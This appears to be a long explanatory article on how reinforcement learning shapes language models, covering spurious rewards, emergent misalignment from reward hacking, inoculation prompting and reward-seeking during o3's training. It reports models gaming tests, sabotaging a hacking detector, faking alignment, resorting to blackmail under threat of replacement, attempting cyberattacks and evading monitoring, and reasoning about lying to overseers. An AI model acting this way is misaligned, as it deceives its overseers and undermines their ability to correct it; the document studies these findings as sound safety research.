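The habit that random rewards strengthened may have included recalling memorized test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly. Llama 3.1 8B completed 3.8% and answered 2.4% correctly. On a newer test, the Qwen model completed none of the problems and answered 2% correctly. This is strong evidence that Qwen's pretraining data contained much of MATH-500.

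Wu, Zhang and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems from random numbers, so the model could not have memorized them. Correct rewards steadily raised accuracy on these problems. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly made the model worse. They concluded that contamination, rather than mathematical strength, explained the earlier results. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly proposes that training with spurious rewards switches Qwen2.5 from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

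Shao and colleagues' own results partly support the objection. On the 2024 AIME, random rewards raised the model's score by 10.2 points, and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. Correct rewards had a clear advantage on the 2025 exam, which came after the model's training data ended. All the other rewards changed the score on that exam by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

The arithmetic test doesn't separate mathematical strength from memorization, though. Its problems are long chains of calculations with decimal answers, and Qwen's accuracy falls as the chains get longer. A model could be good at ordinary competition problems without being good at these. To tell the two apart, researchers need problems that the model has not seen but can already solve fairly often.

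Reported gains from RL can also be misleading when the starting model's score is too low. Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that the official chat template made the Qwen base models much less accurate, and that much of the 7B maths model's apparent gain from RL only brought it back to its score without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven popular RL papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardized scores for the same models. They found that most of the papers understated the starting scores, and that in quite a few cases the model was worse after RL than before when measured properly. A model that has only learned to put its answer where the grader checks has changed a habit but hasn't become better at mathematics.

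### When uninformative rewards help

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, looked for problems on which models were strong but had not memorized the answers. They measured strength by pass@k and tested for memorization by giving models part of each problem. The Operation questions in a reasoning benchmark called KOR-Bench met both conditions for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Neither model could complete a single question from the part it saw. SynLogic, a set of logic puzzles, was unfamiliar and hard for both models. The table shows the percentage they got right:

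| Model and test | Before RL | Correct rewards | Random rewards | Wrong answers rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 57.5 | 57.0 |
| Qwen, Operation | 27.2 | 82.4 | 53.6 | 60.8 |
| Qwen, SynLogic | 1.5 | 42.6 | 10.2 | 0.0 |
| Llama, MATH-500 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 26.8 | 26.4 |
| Llama, Operation | 60.4 | 76.0 | 69.2 | 70.0 |
| Llama, SynLogic | 0.8 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

Correct rewards worked best throughout. Random and wrong rewards also helped both models on the Operation questions, so the gains don't require memorization or a Qwen model. Better formatting doesn't seem to fully explain them, since rewarding format alone brought Qwen only to 37.2% on these questions. On most of the unfamiliar tests, the uninformative rewards did nothing or made the models worse.

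Familiarity with a task only roughly predicts when this happens. Random rewards raised Qwen's score on SynLogic by almost nine points, even though the model was weak on that task. Rewarding wrong answers lowered its score from 17.2% to 12.8% on the Counterfactual questions, which the team also classed as familiar.

The same process appears when a model is trained only on its wrong answers. Wu, Wang and colleagues made Qwen's incorrect answers less likely and ignored its correct ones. Its score on MATH-500 rose to 68.7%, nearly as high as with ordinary RL, but its score on SynLogic stayed at 1.5%. When they rewarded only correct answers, Qwen reached 24.8% on SynLogic. Making wrong answers less likely raises the probability of whatever else the model tends to write. Much of this is correct on familiar problems, but on unfamiliar ones the model seldom succeeds and needs a reward for the few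 answers it gets right.

A later experiment is further evidence that random-reward gains are not peculiar to Qwen. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo 2 model with coin-toss rewards on prompts in which random tokens replaced the questions. When the prompts still included an instruction to solve a maths problem, accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, the results were sharply different. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern. The instruction was apparently enough to make the models write in a way suited to mathematics, and some of the random updates reinforced that way of writing.

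The ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* therefore recommends random rewards as a control. If a new training method raises a score no more than random rewards do, the improvement is weak evidence that the method's reward taught the model anything.

### How rare the habits were

Most of the habits in these experiments were already common. Before RL, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code in 65% of its answers, and TinyGSM's format accounted for 28% of answers in the run where it overtook a more common format. Wu, Wang and colleagues started from a rarer behaviour when they trained Qwen on a single logic puzzle that it had solved in 1 of 16 attempts. Within a few dozen steps, it was solving the puzzle most of the time, and it improved on other puzzles of the same kind but not on different ones. It could not learn from a puzzle it had never solved. The formula is still the main support for the claim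 that RL can make a behaviour found in one in a thousand answers appear in nearly all of them.

Selection alone can make a rare behavior common if the model samples it, it gets a higher reward than the alternatives, and nothing penalizes it. The formula contains only probabilities and rewards, so it applies equally to a harmful response that meets these conditions. The experiments measured whether models wrote Python or ordinary language and whether their answers were right, but none tested whether a harmful habit spreads the same way.

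## When rewarded cheating spread into wider misconduct

The habits in those experiments were harmless. In 2025, Anthropic trained a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks, and OpenAI rewarded a reasoning model for giving bad answers. Both models then misbehaved in situations unrelated to their training tasks.

The two companies were following up a discovery about supervised fine-tuning. Betley and colleagues (2025) had fine-tuned chat models, including GPT-4o, on about 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the models then also gave toxic and harmful answers to general questions. Training on secure code did not have this effect, nor did training on insecure code presented as teaching material. When training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general, the effect is called emergent misalignment.

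### Learning to cheat in real training environments

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) describe the first experiment in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They began by telling a pretrained model about a few ways to make a programming test pass without solving the problem. In one version of the experiment, they did this by training the model on synthetic documents, such as invented articles, that described the hacks, and in the other they put the descriptions in the prompt.

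The team then applied RL in coding environments that Anthropic used to train its real products, choosing ones they knew were vulnerable to these hacks. The reward depended on passing the tests, so hacks scored as well as honest solutions, and the model learned to use them, as expected.

Throughout training, the team also ran six tests for other kinds of misconduct, none of which earned reward. Misconduct rose sharply on all six tests when hacking took hold. When the model was asked about its goals, about half of its responses contained reasoning about how to appear aligned while hiding those goals. In another test, the model worked as a coding agent on the team's own safety research, helping to build a detector for reward hacking. It tried to make the detector worse in 12% of attempts.

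The synthetic documents could have caused some of this misconduct by themselves. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), a replication from Redwood Research, reports that Anthropic had to dilute such documents to 1% of the training text to keep them from affecting the model's conduct before RL. Jose and Stastny put the hints in the prompt instead. Misconduct still rose as hacking did, but it did not rise in runs where the model never learned to hack. This makes it much more likely that the hacking was responsible.

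### What chat-style safety training repaired

MacDiarmid and colleagues next gave the hacking model ordinary RLHF safety training, with prompts like a chat user's. Afterwards it behaved well on chat-style tests but still misbehaved on agentic tasks, in which it used tools. More varied safety training worked better, and so did preventing the hacking.

The partial repair fits the idea that training mostly changes behaviour in situations like those it covers. Training a model to answer politely in a conversation does not reward or penalise what it would do with access to a company's files.

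Anthropic found the same gap in a model it had not deliberately taught to hack. In tests, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of scenarios that threatened its goals or its existence. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says internet posts about ‘Evil AI’ behind Claude’s blackmail threats*, the company concluded in May 2026 that this behaviour came from the pretrained model, probably from internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself. The model's alignment training, mostly chats without tool use, had made the behaviour neither better nor worse.

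### Permission in the prompt

The remedy that attracted the most attention is called inoculation prompting. During RL, MacDiarmid and colleagues added a line to the prompt saying that hacking was acceptable in this setting. One version, which Jose and Stastny reused, stated that reward hacking "is considered aligned behavior in this case". The model still hacked in more than 99% of cases, but the wider misconduct fell by 75 to 90%.

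Bayes' rule, applied earlier to LIMA's examples, may explain why such a small change matters. Suppose a scrupulous character would hack 1% of tasks without permission, and an unscrupulous one 50%. A hack then multiplies the odds that the character is unscrupulous by 50. With permission, the two might hack 90% and 95% of tasks, so a hack barely changes the odds. RL strengthens whatever led to the rewarded response, and a willingness to break rules leads to more hacking only when hacking breaks a rule. Betley and colleagues' result with teaching material fits the same explanation.

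Tan, Woodruff and colleagues explain the remedy in terms of how much the model has to change. In *Inoculation Prompting: Eliciting Traits from LLMs During Training* (2025), they suggest that an instruction to show a trait brings the model closer to what the training data demands, which leaves less pressure on it to show the trait everywhere. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues turn a similar idea into a simple equation in *Inoculation Prompting: Instructing LLMs to Misbehave at Train-Time* (2025):

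change without the instruction = k × change with the instruction

The number k measures how well training under one prompt carries over to another, where 1 means it carries over fully. Suppose a model shows a bad trait 10% of the time normally and 70% of the time when the prompt asks for it, and training pushes the rate to 100%. Training without that request raises the rate by 90 percentage points. Training with it raises the rate under that prompt by only 30 points, and if k is 0.5, the normal rate rises by half as much, 15 points, to 25%.

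The equation describes the trait that training rewards, but Anthropic's remedy left that trait, the hacking, in place and reduced other misconduct. The equation would fit this result only if the trait were something broader, such as a willingness to do what the model believes is wrong. Tan and colleagues also tested only supervised fine-tuning, and they warn that an inoculated model may keep the trait but show it only when the context triggers it.

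### Rewarding a reasoning model for bad answers

For the first experiments in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) had GPT-4o write correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to 6,000 advice questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers and then asked the copies 44 unrelated questions. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical.

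Training the model on wrong answers made it broadly misaligned, whichever subject they covered, while training it on correct answers did not. A copy trained on bad advice about car maintenance suggested robbery and fraud to someone who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than absurd advice.

Fine-tuning a model on thousands of bad answers might just teach it to copy the character of whatever wrote them, so Wang and colleagues also used RL, which provides no example answers. They trained the reasoning model o3-mini with a grader that rewarded insecure code or inaccurate answers about health, law or car maintenance. In many of these runs, misalignment again spread to unrelated questions. Because a score carries so little information, the team concluded that broad misalignment must be "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

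The team repeated both kinds of training on "helpful-only" models, which OpenAI had trained to answer requests without the usual safety training. After supervised fine-tuning, these models were about as misaligned as the safety-trained ones, but after RL they were much more misaligned. Wang and colleagues suggest that the starting model matters more in RL because it writes the answers it learns from. The selection formula in the last section implies the same, since a behaviour that safety training has made rare must increase more before it dominates.

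The reasoning models' chains of thought also changed. Before o3-mini was trained on bad answers, its chains of thought often included reminders that it was answering as ChatGPT. Afterward, they sometimes included mentions of another character, such as a "bad boy persona".

This experiment is more artificial than Anthropic's, because the grader was designed to reward bad answers. When Wang and colleagues instead trained a model to cheat on real coding tasks, its score on the 44 questions stayed at zero. But the model became more deceptive, made more things up and was more likely to sabotage oversight, so testing it on only those questions would have missed the change.

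### A feature for morally bad characters

The team used a sparse autoencoder to find out what had changed inside GPT-4o. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks each of a model's activations into a few features from a very large set. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the activations, and researchers can often tell what it represents from the texts that activate it most. The team trained the autoencoder on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data and obtained 2.1 million features.

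They ran the 44 questions through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning it on bad answers, and ranked the features by how much their average activation rose. They then tested 1,000 high-ranking features by adding each one's direction to the model's activations, as in the steering experiments on reasoning. Ten features strongly affected misalignment with at most 10% of answers incoherent.

They called the most powerful feature the "toxic persona" feature. It responded most strongly to the speech of morally questionable characters in pretraining text, and in chat data it responded to jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character. Raising it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers in the style of a comic-book villain, and lowering it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine features involved sarcasm, including long passages of mock advice.

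The toxic persona feature also separated all the misaligned models in the study from all the aligned ones. This was partly expected, because the team had picked the feature partly for its increase in misaligned models on the same questions. The feature is more convincing as an early warning. It was already more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the model's misalignment score was still zero. Mild misalignment appeared when bad answers made up 25% of the health data or 75% of the code data.

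Reversing the effect took very little data. The team took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 35 steps, which they count as 120 examples, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, a single ambiguous case. The same number of steps on good health advice reduced the rate to 0.5%. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours had not quite returned to normal after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice also wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, which suggests that unrelated good examples suppressed the wider misalignment more than the habit of writing insecure code.

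### Pretrained material and a small selection

Both experiments fit the superficial alignment hypothesis's account of where behaviour comes from. Nobody wrote examples of sabotage to train Anthropic's model, or examples of villainous speech to train o3-mini. The simplest explanation is that the models had learned these behaviours from human text and the rewards made them more likely to appear.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) later strengthened this explanation in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, which found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering single features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time and brought misaligned models almost back to normal. The researchers then searched a million web documents from an open pretraining collection for the likely origin of these features and retrieved recurring stories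 about villains and domination.

If researchers find a feature by comparing a model before and after it becomes misaligned, the feature could be a result of the change rather than its cause. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this problem by identifying the relevant directions before training any misaligned model and comparing them with random directions as a control. This method gives better evidence than a before-and-after comparison that fine-tuning uses something already present in the model.

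It is less certain that Anthropic's result originated in pretraining. Jose and Stastny presume that pretraining links reward hacking with bad character, but they did not trace the link to particular texts. They also showed that later training can create such links. They first trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on synthetic documents that described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences, a connection the model had not made before. When RL then taught the model to hack, it also began to reason about ethical questions in terms of consequences.

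Undoing the existing link was much harder. Jose and Stastny trained another copy on about 56,000 documents (some 200 million tokens) that described reward hacking as a respectable way to help developers find flaws. The model expressed this view when questioned and defended it in debate. But after it learned to hack, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for hacking models that had not been trained on the documents. By contrast, a line in the prompt permitting hacking kept misconduct close to the level of models that never hacked. The model's stated view of hacking was therefore easy to change and a poor guide to how later training would affect the model.

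These experiments are evidence against the second part of the reassuring argument, that a small change leaves a model's conduct mostly intact. Jose and Stastny used 24 RL updates in a single pass through 103 coding problems. OpenAI's graders gave one score per answer. A model can keep its knowledge and abilities, receive very little new information and still change its dispositions in many situations at once, so a change that is superficial in the hypothesis's sense can still be harmful.

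### Replications and failures to replicate

Attempts to repeat Anthropic's result have had mixed success. Jose and Stastny got the clearest positive result, with five RL runs in each main condition, but they used only one model and one set of problems. The UK AI Security Institute tried to repeat the result on the open models OLMo 3 and GPT-OSS. The models learned to hack consistently, but the wider misconduct appeared only in some runs and on some tests, and telling the models in the prompt that hacking was allowed had no measurable benefit.

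In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (2026), Yudelson, Ivanov and Greenblatt found almost no wider misconduct after training Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B on a varied set of hackable coding tasks. They didn't tell the models about any hacks, but both models discovered some, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its chain of thought. Both models also tried to hack in some unfamiliar environments. But their scores on Anthropic's six tests stayed near zero, except on one test that Kimi had sometimes failed before training.

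To try to provoke wider misconduct, the team also replaced the permission to hack during training with a statement that hacking was a sign of a broken and unsafe system. They expected that a model rewarded for disobeying would come to see itself as bad. Hacking dropped for a while and then recovered, but results on the tests of wider misconduct hardly changed.

Yudelson and colleagues think their models learned a set of tricks and only a weak general tendency to use them. They consider several reasons why their result differs from Anthropic's. Their tasks required many different hacks, so the models may have been less likely to learn hacking as a single trait. Synthetic documents may also help to form that trait by giving the hacks a common name and presenting them as bad, although Anthropic saw the effect with prompts as well. Both models can become broadly misaligned, as they did after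 supervised fine-tuning of the kind Betley and colleagues used.

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) report a similar result for the smaller GPT-OSS 20B. RL raised the model's hacking rate on one set of impossible coding tasks from 3% to 38%. Extreme misalignment stayed near zero, while harmful actions in agentic tests rose slightly. They took their training tasks from Yudelson and colleagues' collection, so the confirmation is not fully independent.

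In a second experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded the model for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems and penalized it for answering harmful requests worded normally. The share of seriously harmful answers rose from 8% to 82% in 60 steps for the rewritten requests, but barely rose for the normally worded ones. So RL can also produce misconduct that stays narrow, at least when the rewards distinguish the two kinds of request this clearly.

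RL with other kinds of reward has also produced misalignment. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) cites a study of open models in which RL with a language model as grader caused stronger misalignment than supervised fine-tuning on the same number of samples, after a short warm-up had started the behaviour. By contrast, the blog post *Replication of Betley et al. (2025)* reports that a memory-saving form of fine-tuning on insecure code made a Qwen model fall back on writing code, without the broad misalignment. One commenter on Yudelson and colleagues' post claimed that several earlier attempts to produce the effect through RL had failed and were never published. If so, the effect is less dependable than the published record suggests.

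### Supplied knowledge, flawed rewards and easy reversal

In Anthropic's experiment, the researchers gave the model its knowledge of the hacks. One objection is that the result may be less likely in ordinary training, where a model would have to find a hack by itself. This objection becomes weaker as models improve. GPT-OSS and Kimi found hacks without help, and the pretraining data of newer models presumably contains plenty of discussion of reward hacking. The failed replications leave open the possibility that how a model learns about hacking affects whether its cheating spreads into wider misconduct.

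Critics can also object that the researchers chose environments that rewarded cheating. Real developers try to remove such flaws, but they don't always succeed. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that developers merged 305 fixes across 114 repositories of training environments while training a system called Avalon. Some environments had exposed the answers, but others contained broken tasks, so not every fix concerned a possible hack.

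Anthropic also had this problem. A Japanese news report on the company's August 2026 statement, ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘*, says that a review had found hacking, broken tasks or faulty settings in more than 10% of the RL environments then in use. Earlier that year, Anthropic had discarded three days of training of Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking.

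The company then tested the effect of concentrating such flaws. For *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker* (2026), Qi, Wright and colleagues trained a large Claude model on 80 production environments that they knew to be hackable. In simulations, the model carried out unauthorized cyberattacks, tampered with its own reward and tried to evade monitoring. According to ITmedia, the model did not behave in a comparably dangerous way before this training. The experiment doesn't show how much hacking it takes to produce this behavior, and a run made up entirely of hackable environments is very different from one in which a tenth have some defect.

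The pattern of misconduct also differed from that of 2025. Qi and colleagues found no evidence of self-preservation or research sabotage. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, contrasts this with Betley and colleagues' models, whose bad behaviour spread to almost any subject. The new model still refused to help with a terrorist plot unless the prompt said that someone would grade the response and a grader was clearly visible.

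That exception is relevant to the last objection, that emergent misalignment can't be very serious if 120 good examples reverse it. Wang and colleagues claim only that the kind they studied is easy to reverse, and they measured it mostly with ordinary questions. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide the misconduct without removing it, so that it reappears in certain contexts. Anthropic's first reward-hacking model looked repaired in chat but still misbehaved when using tools. A test that never mentioned grading would also have missed the later model's misconduct.

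## Whether reinforcement learning forms goals or only draws out abilities

Qi and colleagues' model helped with a terrorist plot only when its input showed that a grader would score its answer. A goal of getting high scores might explain this better than a fixed habit of giving harmful answers, which wouldn't depend on information about grading. The superficial alignment hypothesis covers only knowledge and abilities, so it doesn't predict whether reinforcement learning produces such a goal or such a habit.

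### One coding agent, three possible changes

Suppose a developer trains a coding agent on programs that contain bugs. The agent earns a reward when all the tests pass, and it can edit the file that holds the tests. After training, it might have a new ability to fix bugs that it couldn't fix before. It might have a new disposition to edit the tests, usually doing so even when it could fix the bug. Or it might have the goal of getting a high score, and edit the tests only because that is the easiest way to get a high score on this task.

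Ability is the easiest to check. The developer can lock the tests and see whether the agent fixes the bug. The disposition and the goal are harder to tell apart, because both lead to edited tests during training. They come apart only in a new setting, where editing the tests no longer works or no longer pays:

| New setting | Habit of editing tests | Goal of a high score | Goal of working software |
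|---|---|---|---|
| Tests locked, but the file that records the score is open | Tries to edit the tests and fails | Changes the score | Fixes the bug |
| The grader reliably punishes edited tests, and the agent knows it | Edits the tests anyway | Fixes the bug | Fixes the bug |
| Nobody will score the work, and the agent knows it | Edits the tests anyway | Hard to predict | Fixes the bug |

An agent that changes the score file may still have no general goal, since training could have taught it a separate habit for score files. The evidence for a general goal becomes stronger as the agent finds more methods that training can't have taught it. An agent that doesn't find a new method may still be pursuing a high score. It may not be clever enough to find the open file, or it may be wrong about what the grader checks.

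### Whether an agent comes to pursue reward

Turner (2022) argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that an agent trained on reward will not necessarily end up pursuing reward. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward.

One of his examples is an agent that learns to put trash in a can. Whenever it succeeds, a person presses a button to deliver the reward. The agent's network is processing the trash and the can at that moment, so the update strengthens the connection between seeing trash and picking it up. The agent may later discover what the button does, but it will judge the plan of pressing it by the values it already has. An agent that values clearing away trash therefore has a reason not to press the button, because doing so would train it to press buttons instead.

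Turner argues, against some critics, that selecting agents for high reward need not produce agents that seek reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours reaching red objects as much as seeking reward. Similarly, evolution selected people for spreading their genes, but few people make that their main aim.

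*When is reward ever the optimization target?* (2024), a question posted on LessWrong, cites a reply in which the writer Gwern says that reward is the target for a broad range of RL algorithms. The clearest case is a program that plans by searching for the actions with the highest predicted reward. Turner added a note in 2023 limiting his argument to policy gradient methods such as PPO, which directly adjust a network to make rewarded actions more likely. GRPO, the algorithm used to train R1, is also a policy gradient method, so Gwern's reply doesn't settle whether reasoning models optimize for reward. A network trained this way could still learn to plan internally for reward.

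Pretraining is a bigger problem for the argument. The trash-collecting agent starts without a concept of reward, whereas a language model has been trained on text about exams, graders and reinforcement learning before its first rollout. Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not yet analysed this case. In his account, an agent most directly becomes a reward optimizer if some of its decisions already aim at reward, because training can then strengthen them. He has since said that he considers reward optimization more likely than he did then, partly because language models have the concept of reward before reinforcement learning begins.

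Turner also noted that varied training could favour thinking about reward. An agent trained on a thousand kinds of task will rarely benefit from a trick for editing Python tests, but thinking about what the checker tests for may help with all of them. Reasoning models get this kind of varied training. His argument still shows that RL doesn't by definition produce reward optimizers. Whether it does in practice depends on what a model thinks about during training and which of those thoughts lead to reward.

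### Motives that earn the same reward

Mallen and Shlegeris's behavioral selection model (December 2025) holds that training strengthens whatever patterns of thought lead to rewarded behaviour, and that several motives can fit the same behaviour. A coding agent might fix a bug because it aims to produce working software or to get a high score. It might also have no general aim, only habits that cover the training tasks. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) argues that anyone who takes reward-seeking seriously should also consider similar motives, such as a desire to be deployed regardless of score.

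The earlier selection formula, which multiplies the odds of a behaviour by exp(reward advantage / β), also applies to motives if each rollout comes from one motive and training changes only how often each motive produces a rollout. If aiming at a high score and aiming at working software earn the same average reward, their odds stay where pretraining and earlier post-training set them. But suppose the grader wrongly accepts a trick on 2% of tasks, and only score-seeking rollouts use it, which gives them an average advantage of 0.02. At β = 0.01, the odds of score-seeking rise by a factor of exp(2), or about 7.4, which would take it from 1% of rollouts to about 7%. At R1-Zero's β of 0.001, the factor is about 485 million. Motives aren't this neatly separated in real training, but the calculation shows why a small flaw in a grader could matter more than the many tasks it scores correctly.

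Measuring an agent's ability doesn't reveal its goal. Two agents could each fix 60% of the bugs in a test where cheating is impossible, one aiming at working software and the other at a high score. If they have the same chance of solving each problem, their pass@k is identical for every k, even though the second agent would change the score file if it could. Yue and colleagues found that base models could already solve most of the problems that RL models solve. That finding is compatible with RL having produced either agent, since a new goal can make use of old abilities.

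Token comparisons like Meng and colleagues' could show that a word such as "grader" has become more common in a model's reasoning, but not whether thinking about graders changed what the model did. Similarly, the earlier point that a goal may take just a few bits to specify shows only that RL could instil one.

### Reasoning about graders during o3's training

OpenAI has examined an RL run in which a model began to think more about how it was being tested. The run was part of the training of the reasoning model o3, focused on capabilities, and came before any safety training. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, first reported on it in September 2025. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) gives a fuller account.

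The researchers ran alignment evaluations, which had not been part of the model's training, on copies of the model from successive stages of the run. In one, the model gets an impossible software task and can either admit that it can't be done or claim to have finished. In another, it has to record measurements that exceed a permitted limit, and the prompt pushes it hard towards a goal that honest records would undermine. Over the run, the share of responses in which the model wrote that it was probably in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. On difficult engineering tasks, the share stayed at zero.

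The researchers also tracked a broader category they call metagaming, which covers any reasoning about feedback or oversight that isn't part of the scenario. Metagaming also increased on the engineering tasks. In the impossible software task, the model's reasoning mentioned hidden tests that might run after it submitted its work. In another evaluation, it had to give a safety board a copy of its private answers to a survey. It reasoned that it could lie because the board couldn't check, but then considered that a hidden evaluation might compare the two sets of answers. Elsewhere it wrote, "we only care about grade for this conversation." It also searched its environment for a grader more often as training went on.

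Longer reasoning could produce more remarks of every kind, but it doesn't explain the increase in the measurements task, where metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same. Over the same period, the model did not get significantly better at telling whether transcripts that researchers showed it came from a test or from real use. RL therefore seems to have changed the model's disposition to think about being tested more than its ability to recognize tests.

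Thinking about a grader can also help with honest work. For example, a programmer who expects hidden tests will handle more unusual inputs. A reply in the LessWrong discussion of *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* suggests a rough way to predict when such reasoning will appear, by imagining a model trained only on capability tasks with outcome-based rewards and asking when thinking about feedback would have been useful. This explains the rise in such reasoning without assuming that the model cared about reward for its own sake.

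Another possible explanation, that the model correctly recognized the scenarios as tests, can't account for all of the results. In one evaluation, the model answers quiz questions after learning that a score above some threshold will block its deployment. Remarks about being evaluated increased over training in this version. They did not increase when Schoen and Nitishinskaya told the model that a score below the threshold would block deployment, even though that version was also a test.

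The model's behavior changed less than its reasoning. The rate of misaligned actions in the main evaluations fluctuated but showed no clear overall change. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found no sign of the "bad boy persona" that had appeared when OpenAI rewarded o3-mini for bad answers, and no misaligned answers on two of the tests from Anthropic's reward-hacking experiment. The model also rarely succeeded at reward hacking during the run. So a model can start thinking a lot about graders without learning to cheat much or adopting a malicious persona.

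OpenAI later gave the model safety training and released it as o3. The effect varied a lot between evaluations:

| Evaluation | Metagaming, before → after | Misaligned actions, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible software task | 62.1% → 58.3% | not reported |
| Quiz where a high score blocks deployment | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
| Measurements over the limit | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |

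Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the apparent success in the last row means that the model stopped thinking about graders or that it stopped writing such thoughts down. A model that already reasons about reward might get through safety training by working out what it rewards. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* (2026), a follow-up on LessWrong, concludes that this was more feasible than its author had expected for a model of that generation, presumably from late 2024. Explicit metagaming is rare in ordinary use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal coding conversations and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT turns.

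### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A better test of motive is to change what a model believes about the grader and see whether its behaviour changes to match. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using several copies of the model from the same o3 run. They define reward-seeking as how much a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. This is stricter than Turner's definition, under which an agent can be a reward optimizer without representing reward internally.

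Simply telling a model what the grader prefers doesn't work well, because the model may suspect a trick. In one trial, GPT-5.5 treated a stated conflict between grader and user as a test, and sided with the user. The team therefore fine-tuned the models on invented articles, papers and textbooks in which the preference appeared as fact. One copy read that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop in Python, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. Another copy read the reverse. The measure is the difference in how often the two copies write comprehensions:

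grader gap = rate when the grader prefers them − rate when the leadership prefers them

If the copies write comprehensions 70% and 40% of the time, the gap is 30 points in the grader's favour. If a model followed the leadership instead, the gap would be negative. If the documents only made comprehensions more familiar, both copies would write more of them and the gap would stay near zero.

The gap in the grader's favour grew over the run, averaged over three such matters of style and 14 coding evaluations. This happened whether the grader was set against the user, the leadership or a fictional European law. When the team left the grader out and set the other authorities against one another, the gap between them changed little. RL had therefore not just made the model more obedient to any authority it read about.

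The team then used documents about honesty. In the evaluation, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a restricted tool, and then finds that it can't finish the task without it. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

| Stage of the run | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
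| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 points. The late model was honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, even though the documents said its developers wanted the opposite. A habit of breaking promises would have persisted under both beliefs, so this is good evidence of something more flexible.

This result is weaker evidence of a goal in the full sense. The documents stated which behaviour the grader rewards, so the model only had to choose between two known options, whereas the coding agent in the table had to find the open score file itself. The measure also doesn't show why a model follows the grader. Højmark and colleagues note that the model might value approval for its own sake or seek it for another purpose, such as avoiding modification. The models tested were also copies of o3 from before safety training, which may behave quite differently from the version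 OpenAI released.

The method did pass some checks. The team trained three versions of GPT-OSS 120B to flatter the user, the grader or the leadership, and on short Python tasks the gaps always favoured the one that the version was trained to flatter. The team also tested versions of GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack. This training had raised GPT-OSS 120B's average gap on comprehensions from 33 to 86 points, but had changed Kimi K2.5 far less. These may be the models that Yudelson and colleagues trained, which showed almost no wider misconduct. If so, training a model to reward-hack can make it much more responsive to graders without causing the other misbehaviour Anthropic saw.

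Hacking alone doesn't imply reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) gives the example of a model that adds an instruction to skip any difficult test. The model could do this out of habit, without considering how anyone will score its work.

### How far stated reasoning shows a motive

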